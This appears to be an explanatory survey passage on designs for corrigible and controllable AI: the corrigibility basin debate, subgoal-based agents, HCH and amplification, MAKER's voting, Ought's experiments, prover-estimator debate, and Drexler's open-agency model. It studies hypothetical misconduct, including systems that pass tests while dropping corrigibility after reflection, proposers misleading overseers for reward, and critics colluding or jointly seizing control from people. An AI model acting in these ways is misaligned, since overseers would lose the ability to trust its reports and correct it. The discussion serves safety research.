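No training method is likely to produce perfect corrigibility at the first attempt, so it matters whether a nearly corrigible system would help correct its remaining flaws. Christiano argued that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants that idea improved, and would therefore help improve it. He compared developing such agents to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter, instead of along a balance beam. Harms similarly expected almost-corrigible systems to help their makers make them fully corrigible. Researchers call the range of imperfect agents for which this would work a *basin of attraction*.

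Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, replies with a story about a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and nobody has built one like it before. The builder soon finds and fixes leaks and drag by testing on the lake. But most of the difficulty is working out how the ocean differs from the lake, and more lake testing doesn't help once the ship passes every test there.

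Gillen lists flaws that might go undetected in every test and appear only after an AI system has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. The system might behave well out of habit, then drop the habit after examining it. It might seek the approval of an imagined overseer, then stop consulting that overseer once it knows more than the overseer does. Developers can make bad behaviour disappear by training against examples of it, but they can't easily tell whether they removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test.

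Commenters on the post asked Gillen whether there could be a stage at which a system has noticed such a flaw and would still report it. One gave the example of people losing their religion, who often have doubts for years before they stop believing and could mention them to a pastor. Gillen accepted that gradual changes like this might give people a chance to intervene, but expects most of the important changes to happen quickly, as when someone examines a habit and immediately rejects it. Another commenter asked whether Gillen was simply assuming that the system has no corrigible motive underneath. Gillen answered that this is closer to a conclusion, because many different motives would produce the same behaviour in the tests.

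Harms has since conceded that the basin metaphor makes careful step-by-step improvement look easier than it is likely to be. Two systems may be almost equally corrigible but have very different internal designs, so the last improvement might require a new architecture instead of a small adjustment. He still considers corrigibility the best available target. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, he defended it as the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control, while Gillen doubted that it would produce better behaviour on a sufficiently early try.

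Neither side has experiments on the kind of system they disagree about. Gillen's argument is much weaker for a component that schedules cranes for one week and never modifies itself, because tests of that component can closely resemble its job. The argument is stronger for a planning component that learns for three years and helps design its own replacement.

### What a subgoal requires that a terminal goal does not

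The designs described so far either add corrigibility to a goal or make corrigibility the goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that any instrumental goal, or subgoal, already comes with something like corrigibility.

A baker who wants to make one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder and has to go out for some. If the oven melts just after the baker gets the cocoa, or the eggs break in the rush to the shop, there will be no cake. Getting cocoa therefore has the unstated condition that it must not make the other steps much harder.

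More conditions apply when the cake itself is a subgoal. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a chef who cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant and has to bake a cake for a customer. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, and so avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that any of a wide range of dishes might need. Other chefs are working in the same kitchen, so a chef who uses some eggs must put the rest back where the others will look for them, or say where they are. A chef with a subgoal therefore has reason to be predictable and to keep information visible.

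This reverses the usual argument about instrumental convergence. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, so a chef whose terminal goal was one cake would grab them all at the start. But a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed keeps them available for other dishes, and may clean a counter that someone else is about to need.

On this argument, a designer who divides up work might lose these conditions. Suppose a planner tells a separate component to obtain 60 spare filters and rewards it for nothing else. Obtaining filters is a subgoal for the planner but the terminal goal for the component. The component has no reason to leave money for the pipeline or record where it stored the filters unless the planner includes those conditions in the assignment.

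Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs a terminal goal at all. An agent that handles complicated tasks must already be able to pursue subgoals, so its highest goals could be of the same kind. Such an agent would avoid interfering with the things nearly everyone's plans require, stay predictable, and let others find out what it was doing. It could do this without knowing other people's final aims. They consider such an agent much safer. Unlike an agent that only tries to have little impact, it would actively help others understand its behaviour.

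The post proposes research and contains no formal definition or experiment. To develop the theory, Wentworth and Lorell suggest taking a class of optimisation problems, splitting each into subproblems, and writing out the conditions that each subproblem must respect. Conditions that kept recurring could define the new kind of goal. For experiments, they suggest training a system to work on shared goals with many copies of itself, or with other systems, in a varied environment, and seeing what it learns.

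### Prices as a way to pass on other tasks' needs

A commenter on the post proposed a way to make these conditions precise. A single planner with too many robots to coordinate directly could simulate a market, with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. Each subtask would then be done in whatever way was best for it at those prices. Another commenter identified the mathematics behind this as *duality*, in which solving a problem of dividing up resources also produces a set of prices.

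Suppose two tasks on the plant's building site share five hours of crane time. Each extra hour helps a task less than the one before.

| | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Task B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The five most valuable hours are worth 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, for a total of 35, so the best joint plan gives three hours to A and two to B. Suppose the planner instead charges 4.5 per hour and each task chooses separately. Task A takes the hours worth 9, 7 and 5 but not the one worth 3. Task B takes those worth 8 and 6 but not the one worth 4. This matches the best plan, though neither task uses information about the other. Any price between 4 and 5 gives the same result. At 3.5 the tasks would request six hours, and at 5.5 they would leave one of the five unused.

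No other plan can do better. At a price of 4.5 per hour, A keeps 21 − 13.5 = 7.5 after paying and B keeps 14 − 9 = 5, and neither could keep more by buying a different number of hours. Any plan's total value is what the tasks keep plus what they pay. With five hours or fewer, they keep at most 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 and pay at most 5 × 4.5 = 22.5, so no plan can be worth more than 12.5 + 22.5 = 35.

In this version, the price serves the same purpose as the chef's unstated conditions. It lets A know how much the rest of the project needs the crane, but not why.

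However, the prices must cover everything that matters. Suppose that A blocks the road to the pipeline whenever it uses the crane, and that each blocked hour loses the project 3 points, which nobody has included in the price. A's hours are then worth 6, 4, 2 and 0 to the project, and the best plan is two hours for A and three for B, worth 6 + 4 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 28. Both tasks follow the rules, but at the old price they still choose three hours for A and two for B, so the project gets 35 − 9 = 26. If each blocked hour lost the project 10 points, the same choices would leave 35 − 30 = 5, while giving A no hours would leave 20.

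The planner can correct the smaller error by charging A another 3 points an hour for the road and lowering the crane's price to 3. Task A then buys two hours and B buys three. If the planner added the road charge without changing the crane's price, two hours would go unused. Each newly discovered side effect may therefore require changing other prices too.

The commenter who proposed the market didn't consider side effects a problem, because a single planner doing all this internally would notice them and price them. Harms thought this was mostly right but had doubts about dealing with people, who react in complicated and chaotic ways. Calculating the price of damage to one's reputation might be harder than being cautious. The problem is worse in a system of separate components, because somebody first has to discover that the road is blocked, and A has no reason to report it.

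The commenters also agreed that the theorem requires each task's demand to be independent of the others'. Suppose two design components can each use either of two drawing programs, and each benefits if they both use the same one. The arrangement is stable whichever program they share, so prices alone don't determine which one they will use. In other cases, no stable prices exist.

### Whether an agent without a terminal goal would respect outsiders

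Harms raised a more basic objection in the discussion of *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*. The chefs all want the same restaurant to succeed, and two agents who know they share an aim will naturally keep each other informed, whether or not anyone calls their goals instrumental. The story also leaves out the owner, who directs the chefs towards that aim. Harms agreed that an agent wants its own subprocesses to accept correction, but the harder task is to build an AI that remains like someone else's limb after it becomes far more powerful than that person.

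He predicted that an agent pursuing only generally useful things would be fairly easy to build, and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He saw nothing that would make it respect people with other aims, and asked whether anyone else would be allowed to spend the money in its pocket.

Wentworth replied that Harms was thinking about agents when the idea concerns goals. He pictures each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints that keep it from interfering with other subgoals. He hopes the constraints will be roughly the same for many different terminal goals. If they are, an agent could obey them without knowing which terminal goal it serves. It might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but it would make them easy for others to use and build them only in ways that did not obstruct other plans.

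Harms called this a neat idea and said he had misunderstood it. An agent with a terminal goal can check each action against that goal, while an agent without one would have only the constraints to keep its actions in check. He expects constraints to be either too weak to stop a clever agent or so strict that it can't act. A corrigible agent avoids the second problem by asking its principal when an action looks unusual, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent doesn't necessarily have a principal. Wentworth said he did not expect hard constraints either, and restated the idea in terms of the market. Many terminal goals might lead to similar ways of dividing property rights, and the agent would respect that division.

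Wentworth's reply explains how an agent might respect outsiders, but gives little reason to think the constraints would protect what outsiders care about. Suppose the plant's brine would destroy a spawning ground that only a few local fishermen use. An agent that protects what nearly everyone's plans require might keep the harbour open and the electricity on, and still discharge the brine there. Commenters made similar points about a restaurant kitchen, whose rules do little for the cockroaches, and about loud music in a wood at night, which disturbs no people but may disturb the squirrels. One thought the agent would still need to be told whose interests count, although perhaps the instruction could be much less precise than a full account of human values.

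Subgoals within a single organisation can also conflict. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation temporarily stops the other chefs from cooking or earning money, even though they may all want the restaurant to succeed. Another commenter pointed to police work and war, where leaving resources available and making plans visible would help an opponent.

The last comment on the post is about the problem of unequal power. The chef leaves eggs for the others because the restaurant needs their dishes. If one chef could cook everything alone, the restaurant's success would give that chef no reason to leave anything for the others. Likewise, an agent powerful enough to do without people would have no instrumental reason to protect their plans, so its respect for people would have to come from a goal that somebody gave it.

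## Splitting a task among many short-lived workers

One way to keep any component from becoming powerful enough to work without the others is to divide the task so finely that none could finish it alone. Each worker receives one question, has perhaps an hour to answer it, and then stops. If the question is too big for an hour, the worker splits it into smaller questions and hands them to fresh copies of itself.

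*Factored cognition* is the idea that difficult thinking can be divided among workers who each see only a small part of the problem. If that is true, a system could reach complicated goals without any part working for long or understanding the whole problem.

### A person who consults copies of himself

Christiano's purest version of the idea, from 2016, is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies.

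1. A copy of Hugh receives a question and a fixed amount of time.
2. If he can answer it in that time, he does.
3. Otherwise he writes smaller questions and sends each one to a new copy, who starts at step 1.
4. When the answers come back, he combines them or asks more questions, then returns one answer to whoever asked him.

In the desalination project, the question at the top of the tree might be whether to put the brine outfall at the northern headland or the harbour mouth. Part of the tree could look like this.

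- Where would the brine go from each site?
  - How fast do the currents run, and in which direction?
  - How salty could the water become at the nearest fishing ground?
- What would each outfall cost?
  - How long a pipe does each site need?
  - What did similar pipes cost elsewhere?
- What could go wrong at each site?

The worker estimating pipe lengths doesn't need to know about the fishing ground, but the worker at the top has to decide how much extra money is worth spending to protect it. Combining answers therefore involves value judgements as well as facts. The workers can also overlook something. If none of them asks where the brine goes, they could choose the closed lagoon, as the maximiser did.

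HCH is an ideal to approximate. With ten levels and ten questions per worker, the tree contains 1,111,111,111 workers, who would need about three million years of labour at a day each. The definition also has gaps. If Hugh passes on a question unchanged, so does his copy, and nobody does the work. Each question must therefore be smaller than the one it came from. If a question can lead back to itself, several answers may satisfy the definition. One of them could be a message so persuasive that everyone who reads it passes it on.

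### Training a model to imitate the tree

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a way to approximate such a tree without hiring a billion people. In *iterated amplification*, a person H answers questions with help from several copies of a model X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team. X learns to imitate the team, and the improved X then supplies the team's next set of helpers:

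X₁ imitates Amplifyᴴ(X₀), X₂ imitates Amplifyᴴ(X₁), and so on.

X's answers are random at first, so the person is effectively working alone, and X learns to copy the simplest answers. Once X can determine how long each pipe must be, the person can use it to compare costs, which X then learns to do. Later X can help compare the outfalls. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that X imitates, although nobody runs the whole tree.

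A person would be too slow to produce all the training examples, so the published method runs four processes at once.

1. The person splits sample questions, gets answers from X and combines them, while the system records every decision.
2. A second model learns to predict the person's decisions.
3. That second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with copies of X.
4. X trains on the resulting questions and answers.

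*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the basic loop imitative amplification. It describes a version in which the person, with the model's help, also inspects the model whenever it changes. This resembles MONA, in which an overseer approves single steps, except that here the overseer's ability grows with the model's.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after, for example, 40 repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. This can be split by asking where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from there is after 20 more. The models learned each problem from 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine answers, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

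This shows that the loop can be stable and that splitting a question can be much easier to learn than answering it. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it is no evidence that people can split real questions, because a hand-written program did all the splitting.

The trained model also loses part of the tree's safety appeal. An engineer could inspect each small question and answer in HCH, but the trained model answers in one go and doesn't necessarily produce them. Christiano and colleagues expect that its internal method will generally not follow the tree's steps.

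### How errors add up and how voting removes them

In the shuffle experiments, the team was slightly less accurate on deeper questions than X was on the questions one level below, because the team needed several of X's answers to all be right. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, s steps all succeed with probability pˢ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

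Small steps also make errors easier to remove, because having several workers answer the same question and vote takes little compute. In a simple model, each step has one right and one wrong answer. Fresh workers vote one at a time, each choosing the right answer with probability p, and voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins despite w wrong votes. It has k + w right votes, so its probability is

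pᵏ⁺ʷ (1 − p)ʷ.

Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins, with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ⁺ʷ pʷ.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every sequence that ends in a right decision has exactly one mirror image that ends in a wrong one, so the total probabilities have the same ratio. They also add up to 1, because the voting is certain to end eventually. Therefore

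P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance that a task with s steps succeeds is this probability raised to the power s. For p = 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, which gives the following results for a task of 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Average votes per step | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | effectively 0 |
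| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the system makes about 1.08 wrong decisions on average, and the chance of making none is e^(−1.08), or 34%. Requiring one more vote makes each decision 99 times less likely to be wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

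They also calculate that having each worker do 1,000 steps before a vote costs roughly 23,000 times as much as voting after every step. A worker who is 99% accurate on each step gets all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the voters would almost never agree on a correct answer. This is a practical reason to make tasks very small, apart from any benefit to safety.

### A million moves without an error

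Meyerson and colleagues tested the method with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. According to earlier work they cite, the best reasoning models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added.

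In MAKER, every worker was a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each received the rules, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returned one move and the new positions. The system accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words) or broke the required format, because such responses often came from confused reasoning. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

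A lead of three was enough because the model was more accurate than in the table above. Only about one in a thousand of its shorter responses was wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error.

The experiment tested whether many workers can carry out a plan given to them in the prompt. The prompt told each worker to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not done so, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. A short conventional program can follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to separate execution from insight, and mostly leave the harder problem of finding the steps to future work. In a preliminary test where workers also proposed and voted on ways to divide a problem, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

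They argue that tiny tasks help safety because each worker can have a restricted view and little influence, which makes workers easier to audit and gives them less chance to collude. They did not test this, and their disk-moving task gives models no reason to collude. Showing that each worker is safe would also not show that the whole tree of workers is safe.

### When workers make the same mistake

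The voting formula assumes that errors are independent. In MAKER, workers erred on the same steps more often than chance would predict, especially when the system tried to repair badly formatted responses instead of discarding them. One move needed 18 votes because several workers misread the list of disks on one peg and mistook the largest disk, at the bottom, for the top one. They chose the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the system split their votes between two wrong answers instead of combining them into one stronger rival to the right answer.

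One step that most workers misread can ruin an entire task, and more voting makes failure more likely. If only 40% of workers get the step right and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the formula gives a 40% chance of a right decision with one vote, 16% with k = 4 and under 2% with k = 10. With k = 10, the task therefore fails more than 98% of the time even if the other million steps are perfect.

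Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each worker or using different models. Rewording might fix a misread list, but it would do less to correct a false belief that all the workers share, such as that brine always disperses within a kilometre. If a thousand copies of one model had all learned that falsehood, a large majority would still vote for it.

### Questions that people found hard to divide

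Ought, a research organisation, tested factored cognition on people before language models were good enough to take their place. In its January 2020 experiment, it asked whether judges who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones (Ought, 2020).

An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if it accepted every step based on the combined judgements. It collected 2,722 judgements on 49 of these argument trees.

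Judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65% with one layer of evidence and 69% with two. With two layers, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and a different choice lowered the two-layer accuracy to 59%. Ought could not tell whether the second layer had helped.

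Ought examined nine false claims that had passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political, that the reviewer stressed its politics, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together they sound convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show what a review leaves out.

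Other reviews made their point over several paragraphs, with no single sentence that a judge could use alone. Larger trees might help with this, as Ought hoped. But some knowledge may require one worker to keep many ideas in mind at once. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant guessed that a tree ten levels deep, in which each worker had a day and could ask ten questions, could get from no calculus to general relativity. Another replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

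### Single agents against teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single language-model agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested 260 combinations of model, design and task. In one kind of team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In another, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their outputs. In the other two, agents exchanged messages, one with a coordinator and one without. Every design had the same tools and about the same computing budget.

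| Task | Average single-agent score | Change with a team, relative to that score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | above 45% for most models | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well because several agents can read different documents at the same time. The Minecraft tasks divide poorly because crafting an object takes a series of dependent steps. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though both took no effort to see, and only the third agent did anything useful. The messages between agents used computation that a single agent would have spent on the task.

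Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a checking coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. On held-out data, Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best design in 87% of cases. The small losses in software repair are also uncertain, because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

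Whether a task divides well probably depends less on whether its steps are sequential than on whether one worker can tell the next everything it needs to know. MAKER's million steps depended on one another, as the Minecraft steps did, but each MAKER worker needed only a short message giving the previous move and the positions of the disks. MAKER also used extra computation for votes, while the Minecraft teams had to share a fixed budget. A half-finished outfall design could be harder to hand over, because it may depend on dozens of choices whose reasons the designer never wrote down.

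Teams tended to do worse than single agents once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern holds, better models will benefit less from dividing tasks. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also finds that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with much less computation and delay. The agent starts choosing the wrong skill when the library grows past a certain size and contains skills that are easy to confuse, although sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps. Developers who want the best performance may therefore prefer a single agent, and using small, separate workers for safety may mean accepting worse performance or more computation and delay.

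### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The judges in Ought's experiment missed flaws that a careful reader could have found. A worse problem is an argument that everyone knows is wrong but nobody can refute. Researchers encountered this problem while studying *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to attack, and they repeat this until only a small claim is left for the person to check.

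*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and a guess will probably pick a true one. Splitting each subclaim into ten again, for six levels in total, produces a million small claims, of which perhaps only one is false.

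This is called an *obfuscated argument*, and it is also a problem for HCH and amplification, where the worker at the top relies on many answers it can't check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose spontaneously in earlier experiments on debate. An earlier protocol avoided them by making the debaters write out the complete argument, which gives up the main advantage of splitting it.

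Their solution, *prover-estimator debate*, no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes claims and breaks them into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim. The prover earns more if the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
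3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimates.

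Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and the stakes rise from round to round.

To see how this defeats the argument about primes, suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side has any idea which. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and a 100% chance that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its estimate that the number is certainly not prime. To profit, the prover has to find a subclaim for which 90% is wrong. If it picks one at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it can't profit while it has no idea where the flaw is.

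In a code review, the estimator could likewise doubt that the plant's pump software works, even if it hasn't found a bug. The prover would have to overcome that doubt with tests that together show a failure is unlikely.

### What the estimator's guarantee requires

The main theorem compares the payoffs of honest and dishonest provers. If an honest prover can answer all the subclaims and its argument is stable enough, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average payoff to at most

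P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than one that gives right answers.

An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, one of them is always wrong, which makes the conclusion certain to be wrong.

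This method suits arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence, but not mathematical proofs or long plans with no room for error. If the prover knows only unstable ways to argue for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but a city that needs to know whether its pump software is correct might get no useful reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

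The estimator also needs computing power that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each split must have few subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. Training would have to find such an estimator another way. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later found and fixed it.

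The paper contains no experiments with language models. It also leaves open how to deal with systematic mistakes by the people who judge the last round. If every judge misreads salinity tables the same way, the rewards will train both systems to predict the misreading.

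## Assembling specialised services under human direction

The workers in HCH are all copies of the same person. Large projects more often divide work among specialists, who check one another's results. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed organising advanced AI this way and called the approach *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS).

Each service delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in bounded time. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished. More knowledge of psychology, history and engineering would improve its translations, perhaps far beyond human ability, but would give it no reason to plan for anything after it returns the text. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation makes such a system narrower, because if developers reward both quality and efficiency, a translator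 that uses computation for anything except translating scores worse.

This reasoning works best for services that only return information. A service that buys land for the desalination plant changes the city as it works, so its objective has to penalise side effects as well as computation.

### General ability as a property of the collection

In Drexler's model, the collection of services becomes general because it includes services that develop new ones, so no single service has to be able to do everything. Drexler assumes that AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, and points out that AI research consists of human tasks. AI would then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

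Suppose algae start clogging the plant's intake and no existing service can forecast algal blooms. Development services would interpret the operators' request, ask which stretch of coast it covers, suggest several designs, and then build and test a forecaster. Other services would monitor it in use and upgrade it. The forecaster would contain none of the machinery for building AI. Because it would stay the same between upgrades, developers could test it thoroughly before the plant relied on it.

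Drexler warns that people could use the services to build dangerous agents or addictive products, and that researchers still need to find out how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, suggests that services may be much better at meeting measurable targets than vague social ones, a problem Drexler does not specifically discuss. A service can readily minimise the plant's cost per litre, but "treat the local fishermen fairly" is much harder to score. A city that relied on services might get very cheap water but much less help with fairness.

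### From competing plans to limited steps

Drexler later described how such components could carry out one large project. He contrasts this *open agency* model with a unitary agent, which plans and acts to achieve its own goals. (Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture is a separate proposal.) Applied to the desalination plant, Drexler's model would work roughly as follows.

1. The city describes what it wants, including the capacity, budget and deadline. Several generative models write competing plans, most of which the city will discard.
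2. Other models look for flaws in the plans and compare them.
3. People choose a plan, with AI advisers explaining the options.
4. Separate components carry out limited steps, each with its own schedule and budget.
5. Monitoring components compare the results with the plan and report to people, who can revise it.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes what the components in each role compete to do. It also recommends keeping communication channels few and giving each component only the information its task requires. For the plant, this might mean the following.

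| Role | What it sees | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The city's requirements and the site data | A good plan |
| Critic | One plan and the evidence for it, with no private messages from the proposer | Finding a real flaw |
| Adviser | The surviving plans and the criticisms | Identifying problems and explaining the choice clearly |
| Executor | One assignment, such as drawing the intake | A reliable result, on time and on budget |
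| Monitor | Spending, test results and permit conditions | Accurate reports of problems |

*Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* recommends treating each task as an independent trial, in which the same fixed model starts with no memory of earlier tasks. Some roles need a lasting memory, such as a library of intake designs, which should preferably contain descriptions that people can read and audit. As in MONA, a proposer can still plan thirty years of maintenance even though it gains nothing from what happens after its short session.

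A reward for proposers can easily encourage them to mislead. In an invented example, a plan would be worth 60 points to a city, which would adopt it half the time after an honest presentation and 90% of the time after a misleading one. If the proposer's reward is the expected benefit to the city, it earns 30 points by being honest and 54 by misleading the city. Drexler suggests optimising advice for the results expected if people follow it. Both presentations then earn 60 points, so the proposer gains nothing by misleading anyone. He admits that commercial competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

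Drexler argues that this arrangement can tolerate components that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes. Each proposal or action has limited stakes, and people can revise the plan between steps. He considers corrigibility built in, because any sensible plan includes ways to revise it. That seems right for the plan, but each component must also respond safely when someone tells it to stop partway through a task, such as lifting a ten-tonne pipe.

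### Conditions that make collusion harder

The arrangement fails if critics recognise a harmful plan and let it pass. Drexler expects such collusion to be easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and can observe one another's choices over many rounds. It is also easier when it does not need every system to take part. He therefore recommends many different systems with opposed objectives, little communication between them, no memory from one decision to the next, and rules under which a single honest critic can expose the plan.

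Adding critics helps only to the extent that they differ. Suppose ten critics examine a plan with a hidden danger, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they are identical copies that all respond in the same way, the chance is 70%, the same as with a single critic.

This creates a tension within the open agency model, because Drexler allows one large model to fill every role. Developers can make copies of that model differ by training them further and giving them different instructions. But instructing a copy to be critical might not remove an aim that all the copies acquired in their shared training.

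Critics also doubt that any arrangement would hold against systems much smarter than its designers. If twenty such systems could all better achieve their goals by cooperating, they might find a way to do so that nobody foresaw. Opposed roles may not prevent this, because two systems with different goals could still both gain by taking control from people and dividing what they took. Exactly opposite goals would prevent this bargain, but developers don't know how to train neural networks precisely enough to produce such goals.

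Drexler replies that he only needs to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, and that his critics have given no explicit argument that collusion is inevitable. He also rejects the idea that every component is a mind with lasting aims. A fixed model that answers one question and keeps no memory has little opportunity to collude.

His argument draws on human institutions such as auditors and competitors, but not all institutions support it. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circle small because a rebel can more easily find enough allies for a coup in a larger one. The difference probably lies in how many people have to cooperate. Ten critics are harder to corrupt than three if any one of them can stop a plan. If the city instead follows the majority, six dishonest critics can get a plan approved over the objections of the other four.

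Some who object to Drexler's model would prefer a single system that reasons only about engineering, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about other minds. Designers could not use that alarm on an AI critic in Drexler's model, because the critic has to reason about deception to do its job.

### Bounding how a component reasons or what it may do

Drexler accepts components that are opaque inside, as long as people can inspect the plans they produce. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture instead proposes making the reasoning itself predictable. It describes its aim as building systems whose limits people can predict, which it considers much simpler than building a safe general intelligence directly. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are.

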